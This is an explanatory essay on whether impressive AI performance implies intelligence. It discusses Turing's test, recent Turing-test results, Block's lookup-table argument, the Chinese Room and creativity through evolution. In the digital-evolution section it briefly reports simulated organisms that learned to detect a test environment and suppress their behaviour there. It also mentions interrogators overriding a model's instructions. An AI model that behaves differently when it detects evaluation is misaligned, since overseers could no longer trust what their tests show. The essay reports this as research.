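# Can Impressive AI Performance Come Apart from Intelligence? Setting the Bar for Machine Intelligence

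## What does it mean to say that performance and intelligence come apart?

Performance and intelligence come apart when a system does something that would take intelligence in a person, but does it without being intelligent. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued since the early days of computing about whether this can happen and how anyone could tell. A pocket calculator is an easy case, because it multiplies long numbers faster than any person but hardly anyone calls it intelligent. Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, is a hard case. It learned from an enormous body of text to predict how a text continues, and it can answer questions, write code or draft proofs. In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about the prime numbers. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's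 most famous problem*, reported that independent mathematicians ran the 17 million lines of the proof through several checking programs and found every step valid. People still disagree about whether the proof is a sign that Claude is intelligent.

People don't credit a calculator with intelligence for its speed, although psychologists have sometimes treated fast information processing as a mark of intelligence. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, observe that machines now beat people on nearly every measure of processing speed, and that people never considered rote arithmetic central to intelligence. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* treats a calculator as a very narrow AI system for a similar reason. Many researchers use "human general intelligence" to mean an ability to reason, plan, learn quickly and make sense of things,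 which does not include doing fast sums on large numbers.

Inferring a general ability from a single feat is fairly safe with people, but much less safe outside our species. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam point out in *What is intelligent life?* that a person who speaks a complex language can very probably also plan a dinner and cook it. Language is a sign of a human being, and human beings are good at planning. Similarly, a woman who multiplied ten-digit numbers in her head would have many other abilities, whereas a calculator that does the same multiplication has none of them.

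The theorem is harder to dismiss, because proving deep theorems is close to the center of what people call intelligence, and because Claude does a great deal besides mathematics. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called the result truly amazing but denied that it meant much for general intelligence, since Alpöge had guided the work for months. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the opposite reaction from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, who saw this as the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Marcus is asking how much the machine can do alone, and Yudkowsky how far its methods will reach, so both could be right about the proof and still disagree about the word "intelligence".

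### Performance and competence

Performance is what observers see a system do on a task, such as get a certain score, make a move in a game or produce a proof. Competence is the underlying ability that observers take the performance to reveal. The linguist Noam Chomsky drew this distinction in the 1960s to separate a speaker's knowledge of a language from what the speaker says on a given occasion. Firestone (2020) applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*.

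Performance can understate competence. Tired or distracted people make grammatical mistakes in a language they know well. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) argues that extra demands in a test can make a language model fail in the same way, so a failure is evidence against an ability only if no other explanation is equally good. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) notes that a child may fail a test about other people's beliefs because she did not understand the wording of the question, and that a model may fail the same test because it cannot answer in the required format, even though it assigns the higher probability to the right answer. Researchers also often give human volunteers instructions and practice trials that they do not give the machine.

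A model's abilities also depend on its harness, the software around it that controls what it can remember and which tools it can use. Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models that could not coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi until researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. The models then played reasonably. Whether the system had this ability depends on whether we count the harness as part of it.

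Performance can also overstate competence, and benchmarks are usually blamed for this. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single accuracy figure combines memorized answers, shortcuts, command of language and actual reasoning. It proposes testing a whole family of related problems at rising complexity. On problems about putting things in order, even strong models did reasonably well within a limited range but failed to meet the standard across the family. A better score may therefore mean only that the range has grown. However, the standard is severe, since people also lose track of ordering problems that are long enough, and few would conclude from this that people cannot reason about order.

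### Intelligence, understanding and AGI

There is no generally agreed definition of intelligence. In the 1955 proposal that gave artificial intelligence its name, John McCarthy and three colleagues aimed for machines that behave "in ways that would be called intelligent if a human were so behaving". Read literally as a definition, this counts a calculator as intelligent, since a person who multiplied that fast would be called intelligent. It also means that a machine can't perform intelligently without being intelligent, because the definition requires only the performance.

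Shevlin, Vold and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of machine intelligence*, found that definition too coarse and emphasized flexibility instead. Their example was AlphaGo, a program by the company DeepMind that beat the world's best players at the board game Go. They argued that humans are more intelligent than AlphaGo because they can apply their mental resources to a far wider set of tasks, not because they calculate better or think faster. AlphaGo learned by playing millions of games against itself, but it could not apply what it learned to anything else. Shevlin and colleagues concluded that playing chess or Go does not require general intelligence, and they rated bees and crows above every machine of the day because these animals reach their goals in changing surroundings. A well-known formal definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter is similar.

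In 2019 this test separated machines from animals fairly clearly, because the machines that made headlines were narrow. It does so less clearly now that language models translate between hundreds of languages and answer graduate-level questions in hundreds of disciplines. *How Can the Current State of AI Guide Future Conversations* finds this breadth much harder to dismiss than a calculator's arithmetic. But the 2019 account included learning as well as flexibility, and a system can be broad because its makers trained it on nearly everything, without being quick to learn anything new.

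Researchers seem to draw the line in roughly this place. Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025), in *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, surveyed 303 of them, mostly academics, between November 2024 and January 2025. About 86% counted generalization, meaning success with new kinds of data and situations, as part of intelligence, and 54% thought language models lacked it. Only 32% thought the models lacked problem solving, which the survey defined as solving specific problems in a familiar domain. Most respondents therefore accepted that the models could solve problems, but only 29% called the systems of the time intelligent. The survey predates the machine proofs of 2026, and respondents who aimed to build intelligent systems were more likely to call the existing ones intelligent.

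Understanding is narrower than intelligence. To understand something is to grasp why it is so and to be able to apply that grasp to new cases. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) separates functional understanding, the capacity to use information appropriately across tasks, from the embodied and experiential understanding that people have, and attributes only the functional kind to language models. A system's own understanding also differs from the understanding its output gives people. Claude might understand a proof that no person can follow, or write a proof that enlightens everybody without understanding it. When De Toffoli and Duede complain in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that the Riemann proof offers no insight, they mean insight for human readers.

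Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has several incompatible definitions. Shevlin and colleagues define it as AI that can solve almost all the tasks that humans can. Marcus implies a further condition when he argues that, if AGI had arrived, the Riemann proof would not have needed a mathematician to guide it. A system that could do almost any human task under expert direction, but little without it, might meet Shevlin and colleagues' definition but would not meet Marcus's condition.

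Performance and intelligence are both different from consciousness, which means having experiences, such as feeling pain or seeing red. An animal could suffer while being able to solve only the simplest problems, and a machine could conceivably solve very hard problems without feeling anything. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (2026) argues that even extraordinary behavior reveals surprisingly little about whether a system has experiences. Some authors do link intelligence to consciousness. Pothos and Widdows list self-awareness among the ingredients of the greatest human achievements, such as symphonies and scientific theories, and count its apparent absence as a limitation of chatbots. Their claim is about what intelligence needs to reach that level, so intelligence and consciousness are still separate things to look for.

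### Four grounds for denying intelligence

People who deny that an impressive system is intelligent do so on at least four different grounds:

- Wrong process: the system gets its results by a method that does not amount to thinking, such as following rules or searching at great speed.
- Narrowness: it does one kind of thing well and cannot turn its skill to anything else.
- Expensive learning: it needed so much data or practice that its skill is a product of the training more than of any talent for learning.
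- Lack of understanding: it has no grasp of what its own output means or why it is right.

Critics often combine several of these objections. The astrophysicist Adam Frank did so in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* (October 2026), which discusses an earlier batch of machine proofs. He accepted the proofs as an achievement but objected to the process, arguing that mathematics is a formal domain like chess and so was always going to yield to machines that apply rules step by step. He also objected to narrowness, saying that success in mathematics carries over poorly to the messy physical world. As he states it, the objection to the process is the weaker of the two, because the rules of logic fix which steps are legal but not which of the countless legal steps to take, and human mathematicians work under the same rules.

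*Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) offers a more careful version. It calls two systems weakly equivalent if they produce the same outputs, and strongly equivalent if their processes also match on seven features that researchers can measure in both people and machines. It finds that AI agents actually carry out some of the seven and merely display others, and that no agent frames for itself the problem it is solving. This approach usefully holds people and machines to the same criterion. It also means that correct answers alone could not settle whether a machine is intelligent, because weakly equivalent systems give the same answers.

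A system can meet one criterion for intelligence and fail another. AlphaGo was narrow and needed a great deal of training, but these are separate objections. Language models are broad, yet van Duijn and colleagues report that they need several orders of magnitude more language than a child before they begin to keep track of what other people believe. A homing pigeon has a narrow skill, but it can find its way back over more than a hundred kilometers without millions of practice flights. Pothos and Widdows still would not call the individual bird intelligent for this, because evolution has equipped nearly every pigeon with the skill. A student who recites a proof by heart has a human's breadth and speed of learning, but may understand nothing of the proof.

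Much of the public argument goes wrong by answering one objection with evidence that addresses another. Evidence that a model knows hundreds of subjects is a good answer to the charge that it is narrow, but it doesn't address the objection that the model needed too much text to learn them.

### Two ways of setting the bar wrongly

The bar is the level or kind of performance or ability that a system needs to count as intelligent. It can be so low that a system can meet it with a trick. Shevlin and colleagues name three tests that researchers once took for signs of general intelligence: the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text; machine translation; and the Winograd Schema, a set of questions about what a pronoun refers to. By 2019, systems were doing well on them with techniques that were useless for other problems, and researchers stopped regarding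 them as good tests. Human judges lower the bar further because they have a strong tendency to credit even a simple chatbot with knowledge and insight. Højer and colleagues recall this tendency, called the Eliza effect, which Joseph Weizenbaum discovered and described in 1966.

The opposite error is to set a bar so high, or so movable, that nothing could clear it. In an essay for the Long Now Foundation, the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas describes critics who hold that a model can only ever be a simulacrum of an intelligent entity, whatever it does. His description is not quite fair to all of his opponents. Some object to the process behind the performance, and they can consistently say that no performance would be enough. They make the error only if they also can't say what sort of process would be enough.

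A definition of AI can move the bar for intelligence each time machines improve. *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence* cites an old description of AI as the study of how to make computers do things at which people are, at the moment, better. Under that description, a task leaves the field once computers succeed at it, and "real" intelligence shrinks to whatever only humans can still do. Researchers call this habit of redefining intelligence the AI effect, and Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* takes its title from it.

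These mistakes about standards lead to mistakes about particular systems. Van Duijn and colleagues call the overgenerous mistake anthropomorphism, which means reading human traits too readily into a machine's output. They call the ungenerous mistake anthropodenial, a word borrowed from the primatologist Frans de Waal. It covers dismissing an ability because the machine does not exercise it in a recognizably human way, and demanding that a machine do what people could not do either.

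Desmond and Haslam trace both mistakes to a single cause. They think intelligence is a label that people attach to solutions that surprise them. A ground squirrel looks clever when it chews discarded rattlesnake skin and rubs it into its fur to disguise its scent. Ants that solve a problem look clever until someone explains that they are following chemical trails. If the label tracks only surprise, there is no right place to set the bar, and Desmond and Haslam conclude that the search for AGI misses the point. Their account describes well how people use the word, but it is less convincing as a reason to think that there is nothing behind it. The same squirrel freezes in front of an oncoming car, and that rigidity is a fact about the squirrel that anyone can check, whether or not it surprises them.

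## Can a machine behave intelligently without being intelligent?

Critics who object to how a machine produces its results must believe that a machine could behave exactly like an intelligent being without being intelligent. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing hoped to avoid the question of whether this is possible by judging machines only on their conversation. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block responded by describing an imaginary machine that could reply sensibly to any remark but had, in his words, "the intelligence of a toaster". Language models have since passed versions of Turing's test, so it now matters whether Block's argument applies to real machines.

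### Turing's imitation game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, opened with the question "Can machines think?" but soon replaced it. To answer it, he would have needed definitions of "machine" and "think", and taking these from ordinary usage would in effect have settled the question by opinion poll, which he thought absurd. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, suggests a further reason. Around 1950, "thinking machine" sounded like a contradiction in terms, and one major American dictionary of that decade described machines as unintelligent by definition, so ordinary usage would have decided the question against machines before anyone had built a capable one.

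Turing replaced the question of whether machines can think with a parlor game. A man and a woman, out of sight, type answers to an interrogator's questions. The interrogator has to work out who is who, and the man tries to mislead. Turing asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. In the usual modern version, an interrogator exchanges messages with a person and a machine, both presenting themselves as human. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably pick out the person.

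In Turing's test, typed text hides the machine's body and voice, but the interrogator can ask about any subject. In one sample exchange, the interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well as "a summer's day" in a sonnet, and the witness replies that it wouldn't scan. Turing compared such questioning to an oral examination, which shows whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion".

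Turing thought a machine could think without being able to pass his test. A man pretending to be a machine would fail at once because his arithmetic is slow and inaccurate, and a machine might likewise think in a way too unlike ours to pass for human. But he meant passing to be enough. If nobody can tell a machine from a person by questioning them, it is hard to justify calling only the person intelligent.

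Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of making the right identification after five minutes. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that this figure belongs to a separate forecast for about the year 2000 and is not a pass mark. Researchers now usually apply a stricter standard, under which a machine passes only if interrogators do no better than they would by guessing.

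### Machines that pass

Jones and Bergen ran the game under controlled conditions for *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), and first circulated their results in 2025. They recruited 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 participants from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a person and a machine on a split screen for up to five minutes, then chose the one that seemed human. Jones and Bergen analyzed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages each.

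The machines were three language models and ELIZA, Weizenbaum's rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. ELIZA looks for keywords such as "father" and returns a stock reply, or turns the user's sentence into a question. Each language model received a prompt, a set of written instructions, before the game. The basic prompt contained an instruction to convince the interrogator that the model was human, some recent news, and details of the game. The persona prompt added an instruction to act like an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang.

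The table gives the share of games in which interrogators chose the machine as the human.

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

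With the persona prompt, both models passed, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person significantly more often than not. Interrogators usually recognized ELIZA, so they weren't just guessing. These games lasted only five minutes, so Jones and Bergen repeated the test with fifteen-minute games and 205 new participants. With the persona prompt, GPT-5, a newer model, won 59% of its games and LLaMa won 56%, while ELIZA's win rate fell to 17%.

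Turing's forecast therefore came true about 25 years late. Even with the basic prompt, interrogators identified the human correctly in only 64% of games against GPT-4.5, below the 70% maximum he predicted. But Prolific participants were right only 73% of the time against ELIZA, a simple keyword program from the 1960s that missed the same threshold by three points. Limiting interrogators to 70% accuracy after five minutes would be far too low a bar for intelligence.

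Most interrogators also did not test for intelligence in Turing's sense. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Ignorance was one of the better signs of a human witness, because people don't know some things that a language model would know. Some interrogators judged ELIZA to be human because it was sarcastic or rude, which they didn't expect of an AI. Jones and Bergen suggest that the test measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen adds that the models won by making mistakes as a person would, not by displaying knowledge.

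The persona prompt raises a further doubt, because the researchers worked out what would seem human. Bergen himself says that the models can appear human but may be less able to work out how to do so. Jones and Bergen reply that every program needs some instruction, and that people might also have done better if told to play an introverted 19-year-old. They also argue that tricks of style can't explain everything, since the machine has to seem more human than a real person in at least half of its games. That rules out the crudest tricks but not a narrow skill at small talk, since most of the games consisted of it.

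The result also depends on who is playing. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) notes that the earlier passes came from games in English with participants in the United States, and reports that a language model passed in Finland, in Finnish, which has much less text to train on. However, it also describes an earlier test among rock climbers, in which a model got the slang and facts right but could not talk convincingly about the physical side of climbing.

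### What a pass shows

People have long complained that the test rewards deception and that human judges are easy to fool. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) traces such complaints largely to Weizenbaum's later reinterpretation of the test and finds that they do not fit Turing's own argument. That may answer the complaints against Turing, but anyone who runs a test today still faces the problem of gullible judges. Rapaport describes a user who played Hamlet in a conversation with ELIZA. Late in the conversation, the program repeated an earlier remark, which by chance suggested a new way of thinking about the play. The user was impressed by the program, even though the insight was entirely the user's own.

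Rapaport distinguishes credulous judges, who have a friendly conversation and see no reason to doubt the other party, from incredulous judges, who know what experts expect of an intelligent being and probe for it. He thinks that language models have convinced credulous judges but would still fail to convince incredulous ones. He lists 18 requirements for satisfying an incredulous judge, including recovering from misunderstandings, making and carrying out plans, remembering earlier conversations, learning from experience, caring about truth and having a model of the world. He grants that language models already meet some of these and that parts of the list may soon be out of date. The entries on planning and acting are already out of date, since language models now carry out long software tasks as agents.

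He also holds that the process behind the output doesn't matter to the judge. He argues that we don't inspect people's neurons before we call them intelligent, and that if a machine met every requirement by mindless "donkey work", the donkey work would be sufficient. But he applies this view inconsistently. He concedes that language models seem to draw inferences and revise their beliefs, then discounts both because the models have no separate module for reasoning or for revising beliefs. A judge who sees only the output couldn't apply that standard.

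### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block argued for psychologism, his name for the view that whether behavior is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. He first put the opposing view in its strongest form. Human judges may reject an intelligent machine for its machinelike style or accept a mindless one, as people did with ELIZA, so Block left judges out of the definition. He considered defining intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any sequence of remarks, assuming for the sake of argument that someone could say what makes a reply "sensible" without already relying on the idea of intelligence.

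Defining intelligence as a "capacity" avoids objections that had defeated older definitions. Behaviorists tried to define mental states by how people tend to behave, but a stoic may hide real pain and an actor may fake it. An intelligent person may likewise play dumb, or be unable to move or speak, but still has the capacity to reply sensibly, given the will and a working body. It is also hard to see how anyone could fake this capacity, because pretending that well would surely require intelligence.

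Block designed a machine that fakes it:

1. Take every string of sentences that a person could type in an hour. The number of strings is enormous but finite, because there are only so many things one can type.
2. A very large team of programmers picks out the strings in which one speaker's contributions are always sensible. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
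3. The interrogator types a sentence, A. The machine searches its list for strings that begin with A, picks one at random and types the second sentence of that string, B.
4. The interrogator types another sentence, C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence, and so on until the hour is up.

The machine meets the definition because it has a sensible reply to everything, but all it does is match strings. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun for that exact point in the conversation. Block concluded that the definition is false, because the machine has the capacity to reply sensibly but has no intelligence.

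He accepts that intelligent beings might think differently from people. If we met Martians who wrote for our journals and enjoyed our movies, he says, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked differently. His argument rules out only one kind of process, and it allows for intelligent machines. If engineers gave a machine general means of learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own, just as a child's intelligence does not belong to the parents.

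Block compares his lookup machine, whose replies were written by people, to a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once and looks like a genius until we learn that he is copying each one's moves against the other. But Block adds that the machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers, because its processing lacks any richness. He admits that he can't say exactly what this richness consists of, and that gap matters when his argument is applied to more complex machines.

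### The size of the table

Nobody could build Block's machine. Suppose a conversation has 1,000 words, each from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are 10,000 choices for the first word, 10,000 × 10,000 for the first two, and 10,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, for the whole conversation. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only ten choices for each word, on average, were grammatical and sensible, the machine would have to store 10¹⁰⁰⁰ conversations, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

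Block made a similar estimate from whole sentences. He used a figure of about 10³⁰ grammatical 20-word English sentences and assumed, arbitrarily, as he says, that 10¹⁵ of them are meaningful. An hour's conversation of 100 such meaningful sentences could then go (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ ways.

The programmers could reduce the storage needed by arranging the conversations as a branching tree with a single reply to each remark, so that only the interrogator's remarks multiply the possibilities. Block's figures then give 10⁷⁵⁰ branches for 50 remarks from the interrogator, and the tree would have more branches than the universe has atoms by the sixth remark. Block also suggests limiting the conversation to Basic English, which has 850 words. That cuts the number of 1,000-word strings from 10⁴⁰⁰⁰ to about 10²⁹²⁹.

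Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, not feasible. Because the definition is a claim about what intelligence is, even a merely possible case of something with the capacity for sensible conversation but no intelligence would refute it. Likewise, if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without having a better one. Block also speculates that in a universe with infinitely divisible matter, the machine's tapes could fit inside a human head, but his argument doesn't depend on this.

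### Replies to Block

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, cites the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Block's machine would refute Turing only if Turing had been defining thought, and who find no evidence that he was. Turing needed to claim only that, in the actual world, any machine that does well in the game thinks. A machine too big for the universe is no exception to that claim, just as a bird that could exist only under other laws of physics is no exception to a rule about real birds. This seems right about Turing, but it doesn't answer Block's point about the definition.

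Another reply makes the size of the table part of the definition of intelligence. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avert an "exponential explosion of search", in which each added step multiplies the work. On this view, a machine is intelligent if it replies sensibly without such an explosion, and Block's machine does not qualify. Daniel Dennett, who defended the Turing test as a quick probe of intelligence, raised this objection with Block in 1978. McDermott mentions a similar proposal by David Dowe and Alan Hájek, who would require a machine to have a reasonable size, so that it must compress its information about the world.

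Block answers that this concedes his point, since a limit on search is a condition on the process. He also finds the condition ambiguous. If a machine only has to postpone the explosion long enough for a normal conversation, a cleverly shortened lookup machine might qualify. If it has to avoid the explosion altogether, human beings might not qualify, because our brains may only postpone it.

These points count against the revised definition, but they do little to weaken the Turing test as evidence of intelligence. Someone can agree with Block that intelligence depends on process and still hold that behavior is good evidence of the process. Real machines have limited memory and time, so one that replies sensibly to remarks nobody could have anticipated must be working out its replies somehow, not reading them from storage. That rules out a pure lookup table, though not every other unintelligent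 process. Block suggests, for example, that a hybrid of a small store of conversations and tricks like ELIZA's might do as well as most people, who get bored, misread questions and ramble.

McDermott attacks the intuition that the lookup table is stupid. He says we picture a dull clerk looking things up when we should consider the table as a whole. Suppose cognitive scientists write a program that models a human mind. A programmer could then speed it up with automatic transformations that work out its answers in advance, until only a table is left, and nobody would have to invent the replies. McDermott argues that if the original program had mental states, we should grant them to the optimized version too, so we can't simply assume that the table is stupid.

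McDermott's argument shows that a table could encode the results of much intelligent processing, but it is less clear that the table would do any of that processing when it replied. A book of solved chess problems contains excellent chess, but all the thinking took place before anybody opened it. McDermott could answer that this comparison again looks at the wrong thing, because the table responds to its user and a book does not. But Block's machine produces its responses by matching strings.

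McDermott also notes that the thought experiment depends on restrictive test conditions. The test must have a fixed time limit, or no finite table would be enough. The judges must not compare notes, or they might discover that the same table was behind all their conversations. The machine must also store the pauses between its keystrokes, because Aunt Bertha would take longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702. Outside a thought experiment, people can question a system for weeks and compare notes.

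*Behaviorism and psychologism* objects more directly that Block's machine is unintelligent because of the nature of its linguistic behavior, not its inner processes. If so, a behaviorist could agree with Block that the machine is unintelligent and still reject the lesson he draws from it. But Block stipulates that his machine always replies sensibly, so anyone making this objection has to find a fault in its behavior that doesn't show in any of its replies.

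### Understanding and the Chinese Room

Block's machine does almost no processing, but in 1980 the philosopher John Searle offered an argument against machine understanding that was meant to apply to programs of any complexity. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside send in questions written in Chinese. The man identifies the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and sends out other characters, which Chinese readers take for good answers. He understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because the man does everything a computer does when it runs one.

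According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rulebook and his notes, and the system as a whole may understand Chinese even though he doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and do all the work in his head, and that he would then contain the entire system but still not understand a word of Chinese. His opponents can reply that the man's ignorance proves little, since he might be carrying out a process that understands Chinese without understanding it himself.

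Block was more cautious about a similar example. He imagined a robot with a tiny person inside who speaks only Chinese and has a manual describing how your mind works. When someone asks the robot in English for its favorite philosopher, the person inside uses the manual to work out which sounds you would make, and the robot says "Heraclitus". Block finds it doubtful that the robot has your thought, but he warns that such intuitions are easy to manipulate. The philosopher William Lycan had pointed out that if you were the size of a molecule inside somebody's brain, you would see only particles bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that these made up an experience. Block holds that some systems of this kind would be intelligent, depending on whether the causes and effects among their inner states mirror those among our own mental states.

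Searle's room therefore gives a reason not to infer understanding from good answers alone, but it does not show that no program could understand. It also shows that we have to say which system's understanding is in question. With a language model, that system could be the model alone or the model together with its harness.

### Are language models lookup machines?

A language model is much too small to be a lookup table of Block's kind. LLaMa-3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Block estimated that an interrogator could begin with any of roughly 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences. A table would need an entry for each, about 2,500 times as many entries as the model has parameters, just to cover the opening remark. Yet the model replied well enough to pass for a person in fifteen-minute games. It must therefore rely on regularities that hold across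 many conversations, which is the kind of compression that Dowe and Hájek required.

But a system that isn't a lookup table can still owe much of its performance to human intelligence. Language models learn from text that people wrote, and they can reproduce parts of it. Jones and Bergen found that asking witnesses about human experiences, such as being in love, was among the least effective strategies. They suggest that such descriptions are easy to imitate because the training text is full of them. Interrogators did best when they typed nonsense or tried to override the model's instructions, perhaps because little in the training text resembles this. Jones and Bergen caution that the people who used these strategies may have been better interrogators.

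Block's example of the pun suggests that we can tell a system's own work from an echo by checking whether somebody had already thought of that reply in that context. For a line of small talk, somebody often has, or nearly has. But nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis before the proof by Alpöge and Claude that Williams reported, so there was no proof to store. That proof raises a different worry, that the intelligence came from a person. Block contrasts his machine with a two-way radio, which gives intelligent answers because an intelligent person at the other end is listening to the questions. Marcus's complaint that a mathematician guided Claude for months raises this second worry, and the novelty of the proof does not resolve it.

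The size argument also leaves open what kind of regularities a model relies on. They might be shallow patterns of wording, like ELIZA's keywords but many millions of times more numerous, or they might capture how the things being discussed work. Both take up far less room than a table. Researchers can look for the difference inside a model as well as in its answers.

Block's argument establishes that intelligent behavior does not logically guarantee intelligence, but it doesn't establish how often machines that can be built have one without the other. For those machines, how strongly good behavior supports a claim of intelligence depends on how many unintelligent methods could produce it. Many such methods can get a machine through five minutes of small talk, as ELIZA's wins over real people show, but far fewer, and no lookup table that could be built, can answer hard, unfamiliar questions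 for weeks from people who compare notes.

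## Can a process that is not intelligent produce new and valuable ideas?

People who accept that a machine can answer hard questions often doubt that it can have an idea of its own. In 1843 the English mathematician Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a general-purpose mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. If that is true of every machine, any new idea a computer produces belongs to the people who programmed it.

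### Lovelace's objection and Turing's reply

Lovelace expected the Analytical Engine to work out formulas that nobody had solved before, as long as somebody knew the series of operations to go through. She thought the method had to come from people.

Turing considered a broader version of the objection, that a machine can never do anything really new. He replied that nobody can rule out that their own original work came from teaching or from well-known general principles. He preferred to discuss the claim that a machine can never surprise us, because he could check it against experience, and machines often surprised him. He thought his opponents assumed that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows everything that follows from it. That assumption is false. Go players, for example, have spent thousands of years working out what follows from rules that fit on a page.

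Surprise is poor evidence of originality, however. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that returned one sixteen-digit number when given another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the results to predict the next one. The program was hardly creative, even though it was unpredictable. A new idea also has to be valuable, and natural selection, which has no mind, has been producing new and useful designs for billions of years.

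### Natural selection and competence without comprehension

Living things differ slightly from their parents, and many of these differences come from mutations, which arise without regard to what the organism needs. Most mutations are useless or harmful, but the few that help an organism survive and reproduce become more common in later generations. This process produced the camera-like eye separately in vertebrates and in octopuses, and the octopus version has no blind spot. Engineers still copy designs that evolved this way. The Swiss engineer George de Mestral invented Velcro after studying the burrs that stuck to his dog. If a person had thought of the burr's tiny hooks first, we would call them a clever idea.

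The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this "competence without comprehension". In *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009), he quotes a critic from 1868 who thought it absurd that, on Darwin's theory, something could make a perfect machine without knowing how to make it. Dennett thought the critic understood Darwin exactly and was wrong only to find the idea absurd. He saw the same inversion in Turing's work, since a computer can do arithmetic perfectly without knowing what arithmetic is. In *From Bacteria to Bach and Back* (2017), he compares a termite mound with the Sagrada Família, Antoni Gaudí's church in Barcelona. The two look alike, but Gaudí had plans and could explain them, while each termite only responds to its immediate surroundings. There are good reasons for the mound's shape, but no termite has ever had them in mind. Dennett calls such reasons "free-floating rationales".

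Dennett thought that understanding comes in degrees and builds up out of simpler competences, not that it is an illusion. He argued that a good design need not come from a designer who understood it. It does not follow that a machine understands nothing if it produces good designs by a mechanical process.

Programmers have reproduced this kind of evolution on computers, often with unexpected results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2020) collects such cases. In one, researchers looked for ways a six-legged robot could walk with as little foot contact with the ground as possible. They assumed some contact was necessary, but the program found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. In another, researchers tried to evolve a circuit that produced a regular oscillating signal and got a radio that picked up such signals from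 nearby computers. In a third, the computer scientist Charles Ofria tested each new mutant in a population of digital organisms in a separate environment, so that he could remove those that reproduced too fast. The organisms evolved to detect the test environment and stop reproducing while they were in it. All three solutions were new to the people who ran the experiments, and they met the criteria the researchers had measured better than they met the researchers' actual goals.

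Natural selection cannot foresee anything or accept a loss now for a gain later. Calling it intelligent would avoid the conclusion that unintelligent processes innovate, but the word would then mean little more than "good at producing solutions", and nobody could ask whether a good solution came from intelligence. Pothos and Widdows come close to calling evolution intelligent when they attribute the intelligence behind a pigeon's homing or a bee's nest to the species.

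### Generate-and-test

Evolution is a form of generate-and-test, which means producing many candidates with little insight and keeping those that pass a check. The eight queens puzzle is a small example. The task is to place eight queens on a chessboard so that no queen attacks another. A program can put one queen in each row at random and then go through four steps:

1. Vary: try sliding each queen to every other square in its row, which gives 8 × 7 = 56 new arrangements.
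2. Check: count the pairs of queens that attack each other in each arrangement.
3. Keep: hold on to the arrangement with the fewest attacking pairs.
4. Repeat until no attacking pair is left. If no change helps, start again from a new random arrangement.

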